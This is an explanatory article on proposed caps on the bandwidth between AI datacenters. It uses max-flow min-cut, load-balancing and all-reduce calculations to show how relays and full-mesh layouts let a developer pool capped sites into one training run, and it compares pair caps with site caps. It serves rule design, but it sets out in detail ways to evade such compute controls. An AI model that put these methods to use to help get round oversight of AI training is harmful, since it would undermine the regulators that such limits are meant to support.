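# Relaying traffic around bandwidth caps between AI datacenters

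## What a cap on links between AI datacenters is for, and how a relay gets around it

An AI datacenter is a building full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments limit how many of these chips may work together, because the most powerful models need very large numbers of them. If a government applied that limit to each datacenter, the owner of several could still connect them by fiber-optic cable and train one model on all of them. A cap on the links between AI datacenters would limit how fast data may travel from one to another, to keep datacenters that are each within the chip limit from working together as one that exceeds it.

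If the cap applies to each pair of datacenters separately, the owner can get around it by sending some of the data through a third datacenter. Each connection stays within the limit, but the first two datacenters exchange more data than the cap was meant to allow.

### Why a limit on size leads to pooling

Chips are one of the few things regulators can count if they want to control the training of powerful models. They are physical objects that come from a handful of companies, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and move. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for governing AI through its hardware and describes ways to stop unauthorized owners from assembling chips into large training clusters. A limit on the size of a *site*, meaning one datacenter or one campus of adjoining buildings that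 the rule treats as a unit, would be about the easiest limit of this kind to inspect.

Suppose each datacenter is limited to 100,000 chips. A developer who wants 400,000 can build four datacenters and use them all for a single training run, which is called *pooling*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the same problem with any rule that exempts small datacenters, because several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. They expect that violators of a ban on large runs would turn to such highly distributed training.

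Developers already train single models across several datacenters, for reasons unrelated to regulation. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, reported that power supply, permits and construction times were pushing the largest runs beyond a single location, and that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several datacenters. Microsoft opened a site in Atlanta in October 2025 and connected it to another in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building so far apart, and describes a network of sites that all support one training job. In April 2026 Google Cloud said it could join more than a million of its TPU chips, across several sites, into one training cluster. An owner subject to a limit on datacenter size would therefore already have the cables and software to get around it.

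### What pooled sites have to exchange

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each site usually holds a copy of the model and works through its own portion of the training data. Each step produces a *gradient* at every site, which is a list of proposed changes with one entry per parameter. In an operation called an *all-reduce*, the sites add up their gradients and each receives the sum. They then update their copies identically before the next step begins. If one part of the all-reduce is slow, the chips everywhere else sit idle.

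Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Its gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and a training step lasts about 6.2 seconds. To keep pace, each group of 128 chips has to send 131 gigabytes per second and receive as much, which is a little over one terabit per second (Tbit/s, a trillion bits per second) in each direction. A whole site needs the same speed if its steps take equally long, because it can add up the gradients of all its chips first and send only the total. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs no faster a link than a site with 1,000. The chip designer NVIDIA has built this way of summing gradients into its training software.

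Pooling two sites stops being worthwhile when the link between them is too slow. If they had only 0.1 Tbit/s between them, each exchange would take about 65 seconds, and together they would process about a fifth as much data as one site could alone in the same time (own arithmetic). The owner would do better to run them separately. A cap achieves its purpose when it makes that the better choice, even though pooling remains physically possible. Owners can lower the bandwidth at which pooling becomes worthwhile by using *low-communication training*, in which sites train separately for many steps and share compressed updates rarely.

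Distance is a weaker obstacle than it once seemed. Patel and colleagues put the round trip of a signal between the US coasts at at least 43.2 milliseconds, and thought this delay would be hard to overcome when training in lockstep. However, NVIDIA trained a model of 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, half of them in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia, with a round trip of 21 milliseconds. The split run kept over 96% of the speed of a single-site run, largely because the software sent data in pieces while the chips kept computing. The cluster was small and the distance was well short of a continent, but the result suggests that rule-makers who want sites to stay separate cannot rely on distance alone.

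### Where the idea of limiting interconnect comes from

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp of the RAND Corporation and several co-authors proposed a "fixed set". Chips in such a set, or pod, exchange data at full speed with one another, but their connection to anything outside is too slow for anyone to usefully combine several pods for training. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, also describe an "adjustable cap", in which chips check one another's cryptographic identities before they exchange data, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips, or the total bandwidth, that an owner may connect.

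Both schemes need new features in the chips. Scher and Thiergart looked for a version that would work with chips already in use, and proposed special networking equipment with a physical switch between a fast and a slow setting. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch without seeing what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart suggested pods of 128 chips and, as an illustration, a limit of 1 megabit per second between a pod and the outside.

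Such a low limit is tolerable because a pod that only answers users' questions needs to pass very little data. Scher and Thiergart's generous estimate for its text input and output is 85 kilobytes per second, while the Llama gradients came to 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times as much. The gap is smaller between whole sites, because text traffic grows with the number of chips and gradient traffic does not. For a site of 100,000 chips, the ratio falls to about 2,000 (own arithmetic). Scher and Thiergart also estimate that low-communication methods could cut training traffic to 13.1 megabytes per second. The same site's text traffic would be higher, at about 66 megabytes per second. A limit that separates training from ordinary use in a pod may therefore fail to do so at the boundary of a large site, and a rule about long-distance cables should not reuse the pod figures.

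The other difference is that Kulp's group and Scher and Thiergart limit all traffic leaving a pod, wherever it is going. Scher and Thiergart's calculation assumes that the pods share their results through a central server with no strict limit of its own, but the limit still holds because each pod's own outlet is narrow. Scher and Thiergart compare their limit with a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, also from 2024, to restrict a datacenter's total uploads so that a thief would need too long to copy out a model. Relaying becomes a problem when somebody rewrites a limit on a pod's or a site's total traffic as a limit on the connection between two named places.

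No law or treaty in force in October 2026 appears to cap the bandwidth of long-distance links between datacenters. The rules that cover AI training are based on the amount of computation used, as in the European Union's AI Act and the former US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets in their plan for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training, but they consider interconnect bandwidth too complex and variable to trigger a pause. O'Gara and colleagues come closest to the subject, writing that governance may one day have to cover systems of several clusters, possibly in different countries, but they leave open what a rule for such systems would limit.

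### How fast the links are now

The published figures for links between AI sites differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because they measure different things. The clearest figure for a single long link comes from Internet2, which runs the national network of US universities and research institutions. James Deaton, its vice president of network services, reports 57.6 Tbit/s between two datacenters 300 km apart, over one pair of optical fibers. The finished network is planned to join five sites across more than 3,400 km, with a total of over 138 Tbit/s.

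Microsoft has built a separate long-distance network for its AI sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) states that the company added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year. Scott Guthrie, who heads its cloud division, said at Microsoft's 2025 Build conference that the network supported up to 400 Tbit/s. That figure is for the network as a whole, so a regulator cannot tell from it how much data any two sites can exchange.

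The largest figures are in Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), which describes the layer of switches that joins the buildings and regions of the company's largest clusters. It gives 16 to 48 petabits per second (16,000 to 48,000 Tbit/s) between a pair of regions. At the rate Internet2 achieved, this would take about 280 to 830 fiber pairs (own arithmetic). Meta gives no distances, but that many fibers seem more plausible between neighboring campuses than across several states.

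Even the Internet2 link has about 55 times the capacity required in the Llama calculation (own arithmetic). The required capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and Microsoft says it designed its network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. For a model with 100 trillion, at two bytes per entry and the same 6.2-second step, each site would have to send and receive about 260 Tbit/s (own arithmetic).

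### Three sites and one relay

Under a cap, a *link* is a direct data connection between two places. The most obvious rule is a *pair cap*, which limits the total bandwidth of all direct links between any two AI sites, so laying a second cable beside the first doesn't raise the limit. For example, under a pair cap of 100 Tbit/s in each direction, three sites, A, B and C, could each have a link to the other two at exactly that limit.

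A can send B 100 Tbit/s directly. It can also send 100 Tbit/s to C, which can pass the data on to B as it arrives. B then receives 200 Tbit/s from A, twice what the cap appears to permit, yet an inspector who measures each of the three links will find it carrying 100 Tbit/s, which is within the cap. C is acting as a *relay*, a place that receives data from one site and passes it on to another. Every further site with full links to both A and B would add another 100 Tbit/s.

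For the model with 100 trillion parameters, pooling A and B under this cap is worthwhile only if they can also relay traffic through C. Over the direct link alone, they need 16 seconds to exchange their gradients, and together they process about 78% as much data as one of them could alone. With C's help, the exchange takes 8 seconds and the figure rises to 155% (own arithmetic, with the same step as before and the transfer running alongside the computation).

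While C's links are full of traffic between A and B, C cannot use them to share its own gradients, so a site that relays at full rate cannot also join the training run. The longer path is a much smaller drawback. Light in fiber covers about 208,000 km per second according to Patel and colleagues, so a detour of 1,000 km adds about 5 milliseconds (own arithmetic) to a transfer that lasts seconds.

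Relaying also requires no unusual equipment. Nearly every large network passes data through intermediate points. Meta's design has a central hub with spokes running out to other locations, and its routing software divides traffic among several paths according to their capacity. In a pure hub-and-spoke layout, two outlying sites have no direct link, so the bandwidth counted between them under a pair cap would be zero, however much data they exchanged through the hub. If the hub is an ordinary network building with no AI chips, a rule that covers only links between AI sites doesn't apply to the spokes either.

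The alternative is a *site cap*, which limits the total bandwidth between one site and everything outside it. Under a site cap of 100 Tbit/s, B can receive at most 100 Tbit/s from A, whether A sends it all directly or relays half through C. But A's traffic with its users, backups and data suppliers must also fit within that 100 Tbit/s, whereas a pair cap would not limit this traffic.

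## Calculating how much bandwidth relays add between two sites

With three sites, it is easy to see that a relay doubles the bandwidth between A and B. A developer with dozens of sites may have some pairs with no direct link and others with links well below the cap, and there are soon too many possible routes to list. A rule-maker needs to know the *maximum flow* between two sites, which is the greatest rate at which data can pass from one to the other over all routes at once. A fairly simple procedure finds it for any network.

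### Drawing the network and finding the maximum flow

The calculation uses a diagram with a point for every place that can receive data and pass it on, including network buildings without AI chips. An arrow for each direction of each link is labeled with the most data the link may carry. For a test of a proposed cap, that limit is the cap, because owners are free to build up to it. For an existing network, it is the installed capacity or the cap, whichever is lower. For links the cap doesn't cover, it is the installed capacity.

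A flow gives each arrow a rate of traffic. *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts*, a textbook chapter, requires that no arrow carry more than its capacity and that as much data leave every point except A and B as arrives there. Relays meet the second condition because they only pass data on. A relay could hold some data back for a few seconds, but it couldn't keep doing so for a whole training run.

To find the maximum, we start with no traffic and look for any route from A to B with room on every arrow. We send as much traffic along it as the arrow with the least room allows, then repeat until no such route is left.

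An early choice of route can block a better one. Suppose A and B have no direct link, but each has a link to C and to D, and C has a one-way link to D, all at 100 Tbit/s. If the first route runs from A through C and D to B, the only unused arrows that lead toward B run from A to D and from C to B, and they don't connect to form a second route. The procedure therefore also lets a new route run backward along an arrow, cancelling traffic already there. A now sends 100 Tbit/s to D, which forwards it to B, and C sends its 100 Tbit/s straight to B instead of to D. This raises the total flow to 200 Tbit/s and leaves the link from C to D idle.

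Computers can solve this kind of flow problem quickly. *Skyplane* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner for moving files between cloud datacenters that is built around such a problem. Its version also includes prices and the number of machines to rent in each region, but an open-source program still solves it in under five seconds.

### Why the smallest cut sets the limit

A regulator should not have to trust the software, and can check its answer by hand. The regulator divides all the places on the drawing into two groups, with A in one and B in the other. The links that lead from A's group to B's group are called a *cut*. All data going from A to B must cross the cut, so the flow can't exceed the cut's total capacity. This is true of every such division, including the one whose cut has the least capacity.

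Ford and Fulkerson, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, proved in *Notes on Linear Programming* (1954) that the limit can always be reached, meaning that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. This result, now called the max-flow min-cut theorem, is best known from their 1956 article, *Maximal Flow Through a Network*.

The textbook's proof starts by running the procedure above until no route is left, which always happens eventually if the capacities are whole numbers. One group then contains every place that more data from A could still reach, either over arrows with spare room or by canceling existing traffic. A second group contains the remaining places. B must be in the second group, since otherwise there would be another route, so there is a cut between the two groups.

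Every arrow that leads out of the collection must be full, because if one had room, the place at its far end would also belong to the collection. Every arrow that leads in must be empty, because if one carried traffic, that traffic could be canceled, and the place it came from would also belong. The flow therefore equals the total capacity of the arrows leading out, which is the capacity of the cut. No flow can exceed that capacity, so this one is the largest possible.

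Ford and Fulkerson got the problem from T. E. Harris, who asked how much a rail network could carry between two cities. Harris and a retired general, Frank Ross, had studied the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in a report that stayed classified until 1999. According to *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts*, they drew the network as 44 regions with 105 links, and wanted to know how much it could move and which links it would be cheapest to destroy. They worked largely by trial and error. *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (2005), a set of course notes, gives both their flow and the capacity of their bottleneck as 163,000 tons.

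This match makes the method useful to an inspector. A routing plan proves that the owner can reach a certain rate, and a cut with the same total capacity proves that no other plan can exceed it. The inspector only has to check the additions behind the two figures.

### Nine relays between A and B

If sites A and B have a pair cap of 100 Tbit/s in each direction, and nine relays each have a link to both at the full cap, data can travel from A to B by ten routes, one direct and nine through a relay. No two routes share a link, so together they can carry 1,000 Tbit/s. This is the maximum flow, because all traffic from A must leave on its ten outgoing links, which have a total capacity of 1,000 Tbit/s. With *k* relays and a pair cap of *c*, the maximum flow is (*k* + 1)*c* (own arithmetic).

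Each of the network's 19 links complies with the cap, yet A and B have ten times the bandwidth the cap appears to allow. For the model with 100 trillion parameters, they could exchange gradients in 1.6 seconds instead of 16, well within the 6.2-second training step (own arithmetic). Lowering the pair cap to 10 Tbit/s would bring the total back to 100 Tbit/s, but only until an eleventh route was added. It would also leave A and B with only a 10 Tbit/s link if the relays closed.

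Each relay has to receive the full 100 Tbit/s from A and send it on to B, so the network uses 1,900 Tbit/s of link capacity to deliver 1,000. B is sending its own gradient to A at the same time, which fills the links in the other direction. At the speed Internet2 reached on its 300-km link, A and B would need two fiber pairs between them and another four for each relay, or 38 in all (own arithmetic). By the same measure, Meta's connections between regions would take at least 280 pairs.

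Real relays will often have unequal links. A relay that can receive 100 Tbit/s from A but send only 40 Tbit/s to B adds 40 Tbit/s. The equipment inside a relay may also be slower than its links. *Applications of Flows and Cuts*, the textbook's next chapter, includes this limit in the drawing by replacing the relay with an entrance and an exit, joined by an arrow with the relay's own capacity. If each of the nine relays could pass on only 60 Tbit/s, the maximum flow would fall to 640 Tbit/s (own arithmetic).

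### Chains of relays and parallel routes

The maximum flow depends on how the relays are connected as well as how many there are. Suppose the owner arranges the same nine in a single chain, so that data from A passes through all of them before it reaches B. The chain carries 100 Tbit/s, the capacity of each link, so the total with the direct link is 200 Tbit/s, the same as with one relay.

*Applications of Flows and Cuts* shows that when all links have the same capacity, the maximum flow is that capacity times the greatest number of routes that share no link. Adding links between the nine parallel relays would not increase the flow, because the ten links out of A are already full. To increase it, the owner has to find another place with a path to both A and B, and give A and B each a new link.

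Chains of relays can connect two sites when no single place has links to both, for instance because A and B are on different continents. They can also use leftover capacity when links are unequal. Suppose relay C has 100 Tbit/s from A but only 40 to B, while relay D has 40 from A and 100 to B. Separately they add 80 Tbit/s. If C can pass its surplus of 60 to D, they add 140 (own arithmetic). A rule-maker who adds up what each relay contributes separately would miss the extra 60, which is a good reason to run the full calculation.

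For most pairs, though, one relay is enough, so a rule against long chains would achieve little. Jain and colleagues found that this was usually true for transfers between clouds. In one case, the direct path from a Microsoft datacenter region in Canada to a Google region in Asia ran at 6.2 Gbit/s. Relaying the data through another Microsoft region in the western United States doubled the speed to 12.4 Gbit/s and raised the price by about a fifth. These speeds are thousands of times lower than those between AI sites, and the bottleneck was the public network rather than a legal cap. Still, ordinary cloud customers could set up the relay without help from the companies that run the networks.

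### When every site sends at once

The calculation so far assumes that the relays have no data of their own to send. In a large pooled run, they may well be training sites too, and then they need their links for their own gradients. The maximum flow between A and B is then not enough to determine how much bandwidth the relays add, because every pair of sites may want to use the same links at the same time.

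The theorem still applies when several sites have data to send and it doesn't matter which destination receives which part. Ford and Fulkerson handle this case by treating all the senders as one and all the receivers as one. If each sender has its own receiver, the smallest cut can be larger than the maximum total flow. Ford and Fulkerson give an example that amounts to three places around a hub, each with a link of capacity 2 shared by traffic in both directions. Each place sends to one of the others. Cutting off all three senders from their receivers means removing two links, with a total capacity of 4, but the total flow can't exceed 3 because every unit of data uses two links and the three links have a combined capacity of 6.

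A different method, *Valiant load balancing*, gives a reliable answer for many sites at once. It sends each message to its destination through a randomly chosen intermediate point. For large, steady transfers, a site can get the same effect by spreading its data evenly over all the intermediate points. *Breaking the VLB Barrier for Oblivious Reconfigurable Networks* (2023) traces the method to a 1981 paper by Valiant and Brebner.

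In a full mesh of *N* sites, every site has a direct link to every other, and here each link runs at the pair cap *c*. In the spreading step, each site divides everything it has to send into *N* equal parts, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other sites, regardless of the data's final destination. In the delivery step, each site forwards the data it holds to its final destination.

Now suppose that no site sends more than *Nc*/2 in total, or receives more than *Nc*/2 in total. During spreading, each link carries one *N*th of the sending site's data, which is at most *c*/2. During delivery, the same link carries one *N*th of all the data meant for the site at its far end, again at most *c*/2. Both steps run at the same time as data streams through, so the link carries at most *c* in total. Any pattern of traffic within the sending and receiving limits therefore stays within the cap on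 every link. *Measuring and Understanding Throughput of Network Topologies* (2014) contains this proof as part of a more general theorem.

With 20 sites and a pair cap of 100 Tbit/s, the guarantee is 1,000 Tbit/s per site. Suppose the sites form ten pairs, and each site sends 1,000 Tbit/s to its partner, divided into 20 streams of 50 Tbit/s. Every link then carries 50 Tbit/s of spreading traffic and 50 Tbit/s of delivery traffic. All ten pairs exchange data at ten times the cap at the same time, and every site is both a sender and a relay (own arithmetic).

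No routing plan could let every site in these ten pairs send its partner more than 1,000 Tbit/s. Each site has 19 links with a total capacity of 1,900 Tbit/s. The direct link can carry 100 Tbit/s of the data for its partner, and the rest must use at least two links. Sending 1,000 Tbit/s therefore takes up 100 + 2 × 900 = 1,900 Tbit/s of capacity, which equals the total for the site's links (own arithmetic). *Optimal Oblivious Reconfigurable Networks* (2021) uses a similar count to prove a limit for networks whose links keep switching between destinations. In those networks, the share of capacity that each node is guaranteed to be able to use falls toward one half as the network grows. For 20 nodes the formula gives 53%, the same as 1,000 out of 1,900.

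The table assumes a cap of 100 Tbit/s between each pair of sites. It compares the case where one pair uses all the other sites as relays with the case where every site sends at once (own arithmetic).

| Sites in a full mesh | One pair, all others relaying (Tbit/s) | Every site sending, any pattern (Tbit/s per site) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 150 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 20 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 4,900 | 2,500 |

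Some traffic patterns allow more than the right-hand column shows. If each of 20 sites sends equal amounts to all the others, it can reach 1,900 Tbit/s over its direct links, without relaying. A cap on each pair in a full mesh is therefore about as strict as a limit on each site's total traffic of between *Nc*/2 and (*N* − 1)*c*, depending on the pattern. Both figures grow with the number of sites, so a developer who builds more sites can send more traffic from each one, even though the legal cap per pair stays the same.

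Load balancing sends data over two links instead of one. *Universal Connection Schedules for Reconfigurable Networking* (2025) restates the method as a theorem in which the maximum delay doubles. The added delay matters little for gradient transfers that last seconds. *Breaking the VLB Barrier for Oblivious Reconfigurable Networks* improves on the method by adding one link to each path instead of doubling its length. In a full mesh, the direct path is a single link, so data still takes two links. Load balancing needs no central control, since each site splits its traffic evenly regardless of what the others are sending.

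Few real networks are full meshes, and in sparser ones the guarantee can be much lower. The general theorem in *Measuring and Understanding Throughput of Network Topologies* also covers these networks. To apply it, one calculates how much every site could send to every other if all pairs had equal traffic, then treats the network as a full mesh with that figure as its cap. For example, suppose 20 sites form a ring, and each has a 100 Tbit/s link only to its two neighbors. With equal traffic between all pairs, each pair gets 2 Tbit/s, so the guarantee is 20 Tbit/s per site, one-fiftieth of the figure for the full mesh. If every site sends to the one directly opposite, ten links away, 20 Tbit/s is also the most each can send (own arithmetic). The same pair cap can therefore restrict traffic much more in one network than in another.

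### The limit at the edge of a site

In any layout, one cut separates A from everything else, and it consists of A's own outward links. Relays can raise the flow from A to B up to the total capacity of those links but never above it, and the same applies to the links into B. In the nine-relay network, that total is 1,000 Tbit/s. A site cap lowers the total directly, so the owner can't get around it by adding relays.

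The capacity of A's own links also limits its total traffic with all other AI sites. A site's *aggregate reachable bandwidth* is the greatest total rate at which it can exchange data with all other AI sites at once, over direct and relayed routes. A regulator can calculate it in each direction as a single maximum flow, by treating the other AI sites as one destination for outgoing traffic or one source for incoming traffic.

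Cloud companies already limit outgoing traffic in this way, but per rented machine rather than per site. For the machines that Jain and colleagues used, Amazon allowed 5 Gbit/s out and Google 7 Gbit/s to other clouds. Their planner found faster routes between many regions, but none of its predicted transfer speeds exceeded those limits. With relays, the link out of the source region was the bottleneck in 32% fewer transfers, and the source machine often became the bottleneck instead. Customers could then send from more machines in parallel, up to the provider's limit on how many they could rent in that region.

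## How many sites can share a training run over capped links

A pure relay uses its links mostly for other sites' data and has little room left for its own gradients. In an all-reduce, a site can add its own gradient to the one it receives and send on a single list of the same length, so it carries the others' data while taking part in the training. If the owner spreads this work over enough links, each link carries only a small share, and a large group of sites can train one model under a pair cap that is too low for any two of them alone.

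### Three ways to add up the gradients

Suppose *N* sites each hold a gradient of size *S*. The simplest way to add the gradients is through a central server. Every site sends its whole gradient to the server, which returns the sum. Each site's link carries *S* in each direction, but the server's link carries *N* times as much, so it easily becomes the bottleneck.

*Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* (Patarasuk and Yuan, 2009) describes how a ring spreads the load evenly. In a ring of four sites, A links to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Each site divides its gradient into quarters. In the first round, A sends its first quarter to B, B its second to C, C its third to D, and D its fourth to A. Each site adds what it receives to its own copy of that quarter and passes on the result in the next round. After three rounds, D holds the finished sum of the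 first quarter, and each of the other sites holds another finished quarter. In three more rounds, the sites pass the finished quarters around the ring until every site has all four.

By then each site has sent six quarters, or 1.5*S*. With *N* sites, each sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times *S*, which is always less than twice the size of the gradient. The owner can also send half the data around the ring in the opposite direction, so that each link carries (*N* − 1)/*N* times *S* each way, or 0.75*S* with four sites.

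In a full mesh, the same job takes two steps, with each site acting as the central server for one *N*th of the gradient. Each site first receives its part from all the other sites and adds up the copies, then sends the sum back to them. With four sites, each link carries a quarter of the gradient in each direction during each step, for a total of 0.5*S* each way. Each site still sends 1.5*S* in total, but over three links instead of two.

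| Arrangement | Links | Data on each link, per direction | Data each site sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | *N* | *S* | *S* |
| Two-way ring | *N* | (*N* − 1)/*N* × *S* | 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S* |
| Full mesh | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 2*S*/*N* | 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S* |

Patarasuk and Yuan prove that no scheme can improve on the ring's total if the training sites do all the adding themselves and exchange only uncompressed gradients and partial sums. At least one site must then send 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times *S*, which is also what the mesh requires. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *On the Computation Rate of All-Reduce*, consider schemes in which sites may encode their data in any way. They neither found a better scheme for a full mesh nor ruled one out, but their bounds imply that one could save at most about half the data on each link.

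A ban on relaying would not prevent any of this. Each site in the mesh receives gradients, does a calculation that the training needs anyway, and sends out the result, so no site passes on another site's data unchanged.

### Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, written by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov in October 2025 for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, works out what a ring of datacenters would need to share a very large training run. The aim was to see whether a developer could use 10 gigawatts for one run without finding it all in one place. Sevilla and Troynikov imagined a datacenter next to each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, which have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts each to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would join the sites, which together would hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA chips.

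The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion at a time. It trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The run takes about 100 times as much computation as training Grok 4, the largest run known when Epoch AI published the design.

The sites process the tokens in batches of 1.1 billion and synchronize after each batch. This makes about 1.8 million batches of just under 5 seconds each. Epoch AI wanted synchronization to add no more than 5%, or 250 milliseconds, to that time.

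At two bytes per parameter, the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits. Epoch AI gives each pair of neighbors a connection of 6 Pbit/s in each direction, which can transfer the gradient in about 190 milliseconds. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber, and the switches add less than one millisecond. Epoch AI puts the total at about 220 milliseconds. Camilli repeats the calculation in *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, and finds that about 5.1 Pbit/s would meet the target.

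The network would cost about $410 million. Laying the cable underground costs about $53,000 per kilometer and its 120 fiber pairs add about $6,700 per kilometer, so the ring would cost roughly $290 million. Switches for all the sites add about $120 million. Epoch AI leaves out signal amplifiers, which it estimates would add less than $5 million. The datacenter buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips about $150 billion.

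Epoch AI's assumption that the chips sit idle during each synchronization makes the design look slower than it could be, since in practice they could keep computing for part of that time. The assumed batch size favors the design. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research on much smaller runs, and the largest batches used for DeepSeek v3 had 63 million tokens. At that size, each batch would take about 0.28 seconds (own arithmetic), hardly longer than the synchronization that follows it. Epoch AI also doubts that these particular plants would make so much power capacity available, and uses them only to show that enough exists in the region.

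The bandwidth is less far-fetched. Although it is 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, Meta's published figures for the connection between two of its regions start at 16 Pbit/s.

### The same run as a full mesh

Suppose a government sets a pair cap of 1 Pbit/s. Each link in Epoch AI's ring has to carry 22/23 of the gradient in each direction within the 190 milliseconds allowed for the transfer. That takes 5.7 Pbit/s, almost six times the cap.

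If the owner connects the same 23 sites as a full mesh, each link carries 2/23 of the gradient in each direction, or about 0.1 petabits. To finish the transfer in the same time, each link needs 0.52 Pbit/s, which is one-eleventh of the ring's figure and well within the cap. Each site still sends and receives about 11.5 Pbit/s in total, because it now has 22 links instead of 2 (own arithmetic).

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of sites, with the same gradient and transfer time (own arithmetic). All rates are in Pbit/s in each direction.

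| Sites | Links in a mesh | Rate per ring link | Rate per mesh link | Total rate per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 66 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 23 | 253 | 5.7 | 0.52 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 5.9 | 0.24 | 11.8 |

In a mesh, a cap on the bandwidth between each pair of sites sets a minimum number of sites. At 1 Pbit/s per pair, a mesh needs at least 12 sites to match the 190-millisecond transfer in Epoch AI's design. Halving the cap raises the minimum to 24. The cap sets no maximum, but Epoch AI expects a run over more than a thousand sites to need different methods because of the delays and the cost of switches.

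A stricter limit on the size of sites makes the pair cap easier to comply with, which is a problem for a government that imposes both. Epoch AI's sites hold about 160,000 chips each on average. If the size limit were 100,000, the developer would need 37 sites for the same run, and each link in the mesh would need only 0.32 Pbit/s (own arithmetic).

The required link capacity also depends on what counts as a site. Epoch AI's coordinates put two pairs of its power plants about a kilometer apart or less. If the rule treated each pair as one campus, 21 sites would remain, and each mesh link would need 0.57 Pbit/s (own arithmetic).

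A cap of 1 Pbit/s rules out the ring only if the owner insists on Epoch AI's 5% target. The ring would take about 1.1 seconds to synchronize under that cap. If the chips had to wait for each synchronization, a 100-day run would take about 23 days longer. If they could compute during the transfer, the run might hardly slow down, since each batch takes almost 5 seconds (own arithmetic). To make pooling pointless, a cap would have to be much lower, and even then a mesh of 23 sites would need only one-eleventh of the ring's bandwidth per link.

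### What the mesh costs its owner

A mesh of 23 sites has 253 links, compared with 23 for a ring, and many of them are long. Measured in straight lines, the mesh's links total about 180,000 km, compared with 4,800 km for the ring's. If the owner dug a separate trench for each link, the digging alone would cost about $9.5 billion at Epoch AI's price (own arithmetic). That is about a tenth of the cost of the buildings, but getting permits for so many routes would be a serious obstacle.

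The owner can avoid most of that expense by laying all 253 links in the ring's trenches, each on its own fibers. Every stretch between neighboring sites would then contain fibers for 66 links, or about 730 fiber pairs instead of 120. At Epoch AI's prices, this adds about $165 million, bringing the whole network to roughly $575 million before amplifiers (own arithmetic). Complying with the cap this way costs less than 0.2% of what the buildings cost, so expense alone is unlikely to deter a developer.

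Delay isn't much of an obstacle either. No two sites are more than 2,400 km apart along the ring's route, going the shorter way around. Light covers that distance in 12 milliseconds. The mesh needs two such trips, one to collect the gradients and one to return the sums, for a total of 24 milliseconds, the same as for the ring (own arithmetic).

An owner who wants fewer links can use several rings at once. The first ring joins each site to the next one, the second joins each site to the one two places along, and so on. Because 23 is a prime number, each ring visits every site, and no two rings share a link. All eleven possible rings together make up the full mesh. With six rings, each carrying one-sixth of the gradient, there are 138 links and each needs 0.96 Pbit/s, just under the cap. However, data on the sixth ring has to travel six times as far as on the first. At 1 Pbit/s per link, synchronization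 would take about 330 milliseconds and could lengthen the run by about 7% instead of 5% (own arithmetic).

The mesh is more exposed to faults, which would be more common with so many links. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (Zhao and Krishnamurthy, 2023) shows that the most congested link determines how long the transfer takes. If one of the 253 links fell to half its speed, the transfer would take 380 milliseconds instead of 190 unless the owner rerouted some of the data. If the owner built every link up to the cap of 1 Pbit/s, the transfer would normally take 100 milliseconds, and the sites would still synchronize within the target of 250 milliseconds with one link at half speed (own arithmetic).

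Software can also balance the load when links are unequal. *DualColl* (Ballan and Cohen, 2026) divides the gradient into pieces and sends each along its own tree, a set of links that joins all the sites without forming a loop. The data in each tree flows inward to one site, which completes the sum and sends it back out along the same links. A full mesh uses *N* trees, each centered on a different site. The all-reduce ends when the slowest tree finishes, so each tree gets data in proportion to its bandwidth, and all finish together. The paper's algorithm finds a plan as close to the fastest possible as the user chooses. A regulator could run the algorithm on a declared network, for the same reason that a regulator would calculate the maximum flow between two sites.

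Slow computation at one site can also hold up the others. To avoid this, Epoch AI gives each site a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity, so that a 300-megawatt site finishes at about the same time as an 800-megawatt one.

### The total bandwidth each site needs

With only two sites, the mesh has no advantage, because each site needs the other's whole gradient and only one link connects them. For Epoch AI's model, two sites under a cap of 1 Pbit/s would need about 1.15 seconds for each exchange (own arithmetic). They can speed this up only with help from other sites, which may just relay traffic or may also join the training.

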